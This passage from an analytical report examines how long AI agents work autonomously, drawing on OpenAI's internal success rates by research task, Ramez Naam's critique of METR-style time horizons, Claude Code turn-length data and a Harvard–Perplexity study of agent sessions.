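Companies have begun to offer these memory supports outside coding. Anthropic renamed the toolkit behind Claude Code the Claude Agent SDK to reflect its wider uses, and released a memory tool and automatic trimming of old context along with Sonnet 4.5. Simulated offices, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for training, also provide the missing tests and resets. An agent can practise a negotiation or a booking there many times, but it can't take back an email it has sent to a real supplier.

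### Longer runs without ordinary tests

In some experiments, Anthropic tried to extend runs on work that depends on taste. An engineer had one agent design web pages and another grade them for overall design, originality, technical craft and ease of use. The engineer gave the grader examples with detailed scores, which brought its judgments closer to the engineer's. After each round, the designer received a written critique and decided whether to refine the page or start again. Runs took 5 to 15 rounds and lasted up to four hours.

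The pages generally improved before the scores levelled off. In one run, for a fictional Dutch art museum, the agent abandoned nine rounds of work on a polished conventional page and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. But the engineer often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The pages also began to look alike when the criteria mentioned designs of "museum quality". Written criteria can evidently keep an agent working usefully on a subjective task for longer than thirty minutes, but here one person decided, by taste, what counted as useful. The agent could also discard any page without doing any harm, which makes the work easier than most office tasks.

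In a later experiment, agents built a program for composing music in about four hours, for $124. The reviewing agent could test the controls, and found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. The agents fixed some of these faults. They could also use the finished program to write a short piece, but the reviewer couldn't hear it. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought the program was good but the music was poor.

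Mathematics with a proof checker has many of the same supports as software. The agent writes its proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the accepted rules and earlier results. The theorem statement serves as the specification. If the agent divides the proof into smaller results, it can save each one that passes and safely discard failed attempts. Different agents can work on different parts, and when a proof fails, the checker normally identifies the line responsible. These conditions support long runs whether or not the subject is programming.

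A proof checker can't supply the idea for a proof, and an agent may spend days on smaller results that turn out not to help. The checker also can't detect when a formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant. An agent could work for a week and produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so someone who understands the problem has to read the statement before the run begins.

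## What usage data show about agents at work

Published accounts of long runs mostly describe successes. AI companies' records of ordinary use also include failed tasks and jobs that took a minute. OpenAI and Google have released success rates for agents doing real work in-house. Anthropic and Perplexity have released figures on how long agents work for their customers.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

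OpenAI published its first figures on 6 September 2026. They cover everyone in its research organisation, including managers and the people who maintain its computing systems. An AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. The hours therefore refer to human working time, as in METR's work, but nobody was timed doing the tasks. Fortune (2026) wrongly described the four-to-eight-hour group as tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

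In an updated report in November, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

The September report used a looser definition of success, which counted a task as successful even if a person had stepped in. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. OpenAI also changed its methods between the two reports, so the September and November figures aren't directly comparable.

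METR's curve can be used to convert the November rates into rough time horizons. Placing the two groups of tasks at the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's newer benchmark tasks.

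Some of the rise may not come from better models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). This could raise the success rate if researchers stop assigning tasks that agents do badly, or lower it if they come to trust agents with harder ones.

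The September figures also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. These tasks are probably more open-ended, since it is easier to tell whether a program ran than whether a research plan was sensible. Even before this exclusion, the data included little of the hardest work to check, because high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

A classifier can also make mistakes on the remaining tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier missed some of those errors, the true rates are lower.

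### Which research tasks agents complete

The November report also breaks the results down by type of work. Some figures are for a single kind of task and others for a broad category, so they overlap. According to TechRadar, the three category figures are from August to October. The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

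| Work | Success rate | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Task |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Task |
| Communication | 69% | Category |
| Analysis | 58% | Category |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Category |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Task |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | Task |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% | Task |

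The rate is lowest for writing software, specifically the systems that run a finished model and deliver its answers to users. It is among the highest for communication, which has no test suite. This order would be hard to explain if agents were simply better at coding than at other work.

Task length might account for much of the fall from 79% to 25%. The published breakdown doesn't separate long tasks from short ones, and answering a technical question is probably a much shorter job than changing a serving system. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, the fall corresponds to tasks about 16 times as long, or about 39 times with the flatter slope of about 0.46 that the October rates imply. If it takes a person 15 minutes to check on a training run, the inference jobs would have to average between four and ten hours, which is long but not absurd for work on a large serving system.

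Task length is a less convincing explanation for agents' 35% success rate at launching training runs, since a person who has done it before may need only about an hour. A launch requires many settings to be right at once, and a wrong one can waste a lot of expensive computing. Researchers may also insist on approving the settings themselves. If the classifier counts this approval as an intervention, the autonomous success rate will be low even when the agent's settings were fine.

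By contrast, an agent monitoring a training run has few chances to break anything, because it mostly reads measurements and reports on them. Most runs presumably go well most of the time, so an agent that always reported no problems would usually be right. A 79% success rate on monitoring may therefore require less skill than 25% on inference code. Comparing the two would require knowing how often the agents noticed a run that was going wrong.

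The standard for success probably differs as well. A status update is good enough if colleagues can understand it and it contains no serious mistakes. Inference code has to give the right answers, run fast and keep working across many machines, and a small test on one machine can't establish all of that. Checking it therefore takes much more effort than checking a typical bug fix, though both are code. Building evaluation environments also depends partly on judgment, and METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

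The breakdown is evidence against a general advantage for coding, at least within an AI laboratory. It doesn't settle whether agents do better on work that can be checked. The high success rate for communication seems to count against this, but short messages held to a low standard could often succeed however hard they are to judge.

### Nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam used AI companies' own data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of work agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already argued against a rapid, self-reinforcing takeoff in AI research in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

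The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, which shows success rates by task length for a single period. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end, but that agents were automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

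Naam compares these horizons with an extrapolation from benchmarks. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, so a newer model's score can be used to predict its horizon. The predicted horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as Naam's figures.

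Those numbers both concern software and AI research, yet they are close to the eight hours and thirty minutes often quoted for coding and general work. The gap between benchmarks and real work within one field can apparently be as large as the one people attribute to the difference between coding and general work.

Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Such adjustments can change the horizon a lot at high success rates. If one request in ten is impossible, leaving those requests out raises the October rates from 46% and 35% to about 51% and 39%. Extending METR's curve to 80% success then gives a horizon of about 26 minutes, up from 16 minutes without the adjustment. If more than one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon unless those requests were left out.

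The match between that unadjusted 16 minutes and Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck. Neither group of tasks has a success rate near 80%, so the calculation extends the curve far beyond the data. If the first rate were one percentage point lower and the second one point higher, the horizon would be nine minutes, and the opposite changes would make it 25 minutes. Naam also had success rates for shorter tasks, which should make his estimate steadier, but any horizon in this range depends heavily on a few assumptions.

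He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The rates for the two groups of longer tasks show a similar pattern. Between March and October, the 50% horizon grew 2.6 times, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. On METR's benchmarks, the two horizons had grown at very similar rates.

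This pattern could arise if a fixed share of requests were impossible for any model to complete. If 15% of requests fail because of missing permissions, a broken tool or a contradictory instruction, no model can exceed 85% even on tiny tasks. As models improve, success on long tasks rises quickly while success on short tasks stays just below that ceiling, so the task length at which success falls to 80% hardly changes. These failures matter as much as any others to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone, but they are a poor measure of how fast the model is improving.

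Estimates of task length also depend on how well the person doing the task knows the code or systems involved. METR's contractors, who were new to its code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows the company's systems. If so, adjusting by the same ratios would shrink the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam accepts that familiarity could account for a factor of up to ten but points out that his gaps are larger. He also credits *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, with warning that benchmark times and real times could differ, but calculates that it overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

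The nine-hour and six-hour figures are also predictions. The longest measured 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his OpenAI figure, and a difference in familiarity could explain the whole gap. But the models that OpenAI's researchers were using in October were newer and probably had longer benchmark horizons, so familiarity would most likely leave some of the gap unexplained.

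METR had already warned about part of the problem in a January 2026 note. Benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, so the selection differs from the jobs that come up in an ordinary week. Naam adds that automatically graded pass-or-fail tasks are tidier than real work, even within computer science.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's argument to answer a critic who had cited METR's and Epoch AI's graphs as evidence that very powerful AI was near. The main evidence against Naam's argument comes from METR's investigation of progress inside Anthropic, which was published before his essay. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from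 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

These findings are compatible because METR's estimate concerns how fast models are improving, while Naam's horizons concern how often they complete a request without help. An agent that fails half the time can still speed up research if its failures waste few resources and are easy to spot. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at some point run four or more agents at once, so one failed run need not hold up the rest. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers polled preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

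Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job people can safely give an agent at work. His argument that AI progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest is weaker, because it relies on an 80% success threshold, and faulty requests can keep results at that threshold from improving even when the models do.

### How long coding agents work between human turns

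A study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026 is the best-known source on how long agents work before someone steps in, which success rates don't show. It measures the length of turns, the stretches of work between one human input and the next. A turn may end because the agent has finished or has a question, or because the user interrupts.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, but the very longest turns got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than that, although a single 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median ones.

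Coding agents rarely worked alone for thirty minutes in early 2026, and a turn of eight hours would have been far rarer.

We can infer little about an agent's ability from a low median turn length, because people mostly ask for small things. If a user wants a function renamed, even a perfect agent will stop within a minute. A more capable agent can also have shorter turns, since it may need fewer attempts or run on a faster model. The study's turn lengths also include unproductive work, so 45 minutes spent pursuing the wrong idea counts the same as 45 minutes spent fixing a difficult bug.

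Anthropic sees signs that users' behaviour was keeping turns shorter. New users are less likely to let Claude work freely, and there were many of them because the product was growing fast. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, reports that the longest turns became shorter in January and February 2026, when the number of users suddenly doubled. The longest turns lengthened again after the release of Opus 4.6. The dip is hard to attribute to the model, which presumably hadn't become worse at coding. The recovery could reflect the new model, more experienced users or both.

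Anthropic also points out that turn lengths had grown steadily across several model releases. If better models were the only cause, turn lengths should have jumped at each release, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The steady growth is reasonable evidence that something else mattered, such as growing trust or product improvements. Better models could still have had a large effect, because users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do and then gradually give it longer jobs.

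Data from Anthropic's own staff are more helpful because they include success rates. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

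That conclusion rests partly on a comparison between the 99.9th percentile turn, about 42 minutes at the time of writing, and METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is a task length rather than a running time, and it comes from a setting where nobody interrupts and mistakes have no real consequences. The gap therefore doesn't measure unused ability, though the falling number of interventions does suggest that there was some.

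Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 interactive sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If most turns are still short, much of that time must consist of brief exchanges with the user nearby. Because the analysis counts only interactive sessions, it probably also excludes automated loops like the one Carlini used for his compiler, which are likely to have the longest unattended runs.

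OpenAI instead measures the total amount of agent work in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October, it was using 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. That is about 46 hours of running time per researcher each day, which is possible because many agents run at once.

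This "eight-hour workday" measures total agent running time, so it could be one agent running all day or 640 turns of 45 seconds. The growth shows that researchers wanted much more agent work and had the computing power to run it. The median researcher's use came to about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices in October, a budget few companies would give an employee. Customers who pay those prices might use agents far less even if they trusted them just as much.

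### Twenty-six minutes on general work

Most agent use in Anthropic's data is coding, so the data can't provide a good comparison with general work. The closest comparison comes from Perplexity, which sells an AI search product, Search, and a general-purpose agent, Computer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Harvard and Perplexity, found that Computer did 26 minutes of autonomous work per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search.

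The comparison is well designed because it accounts for people's tendency to send easy questions to a search tool and hard jobs to an agent, which would make any agent's sessions look longer. The researchers compared sessions in which the same person had sent almost the same opening request to both products. A program converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers kept only pairs with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* reports that they drew 10,000 such pairs from 8,357 people, and notes that Perplexity has an interest in the result.

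Matching can't make these requests typical of office work. People may send the same request twice because the first answer disappointed them or because they are curious about a new product, so the sample may contain a larger share of jobs that suit an agent than ordinary work does.

The 26-minute figure also seems to be an average raised by a few long sessions. *The Shift from Search to Autonomous Execution*, a summary of the study, gives medians of 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. If those are right, most sessions were much shorter than half an hour.

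The closest match in usage data to the popular figure of thirty minutes on general work is a run time of twenty-six minutes. Yang describes autonomy in the study as how much work an agent does compared with a conversational assistant on the same task, so the figure was not meant as a limit on what the agent can do. The agent also may not have run unattended for all of that time, because a user can send several messages during one session.

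The same jobs look far longer when measured by the time a person would need. PPC Land reports that the matched tasks took an average of 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer. The 269 minutes is presumably an estimate, because Perplexity can't see when someone finishes a job outside its products, and neither figure measures the quality of the finished work. Taken at face value, though, the data show a general-purpose agent spending about 26 minutes on jobs that would take a person with a search tool about four and a half hours. Comparing the run time for general work with METR's task length for coding would therefore show a huge gap between the two fields even if agents were equally good at both.

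How long an agent runs also depends on the product. Perplexity built Search to answer immediately and Computer to carry out jobs with many steps, so the 47-fold difference in their running times mostly reflects their different purposes. Users accept the wait for Computer because they chose a tool that works in the background.

The median is longer for general work, at 9 minutes per Computer session against 45 seconds per Claude Code turn. This doesn't show that Perplexity's agent is more capable, because a session can contain many turns and a programmer often watches the agent and corrects it as it works. But records of ordinary use don't support the claim that coding agents typically work alone for eight hours while general-purpose agents stop after thirty minutes.
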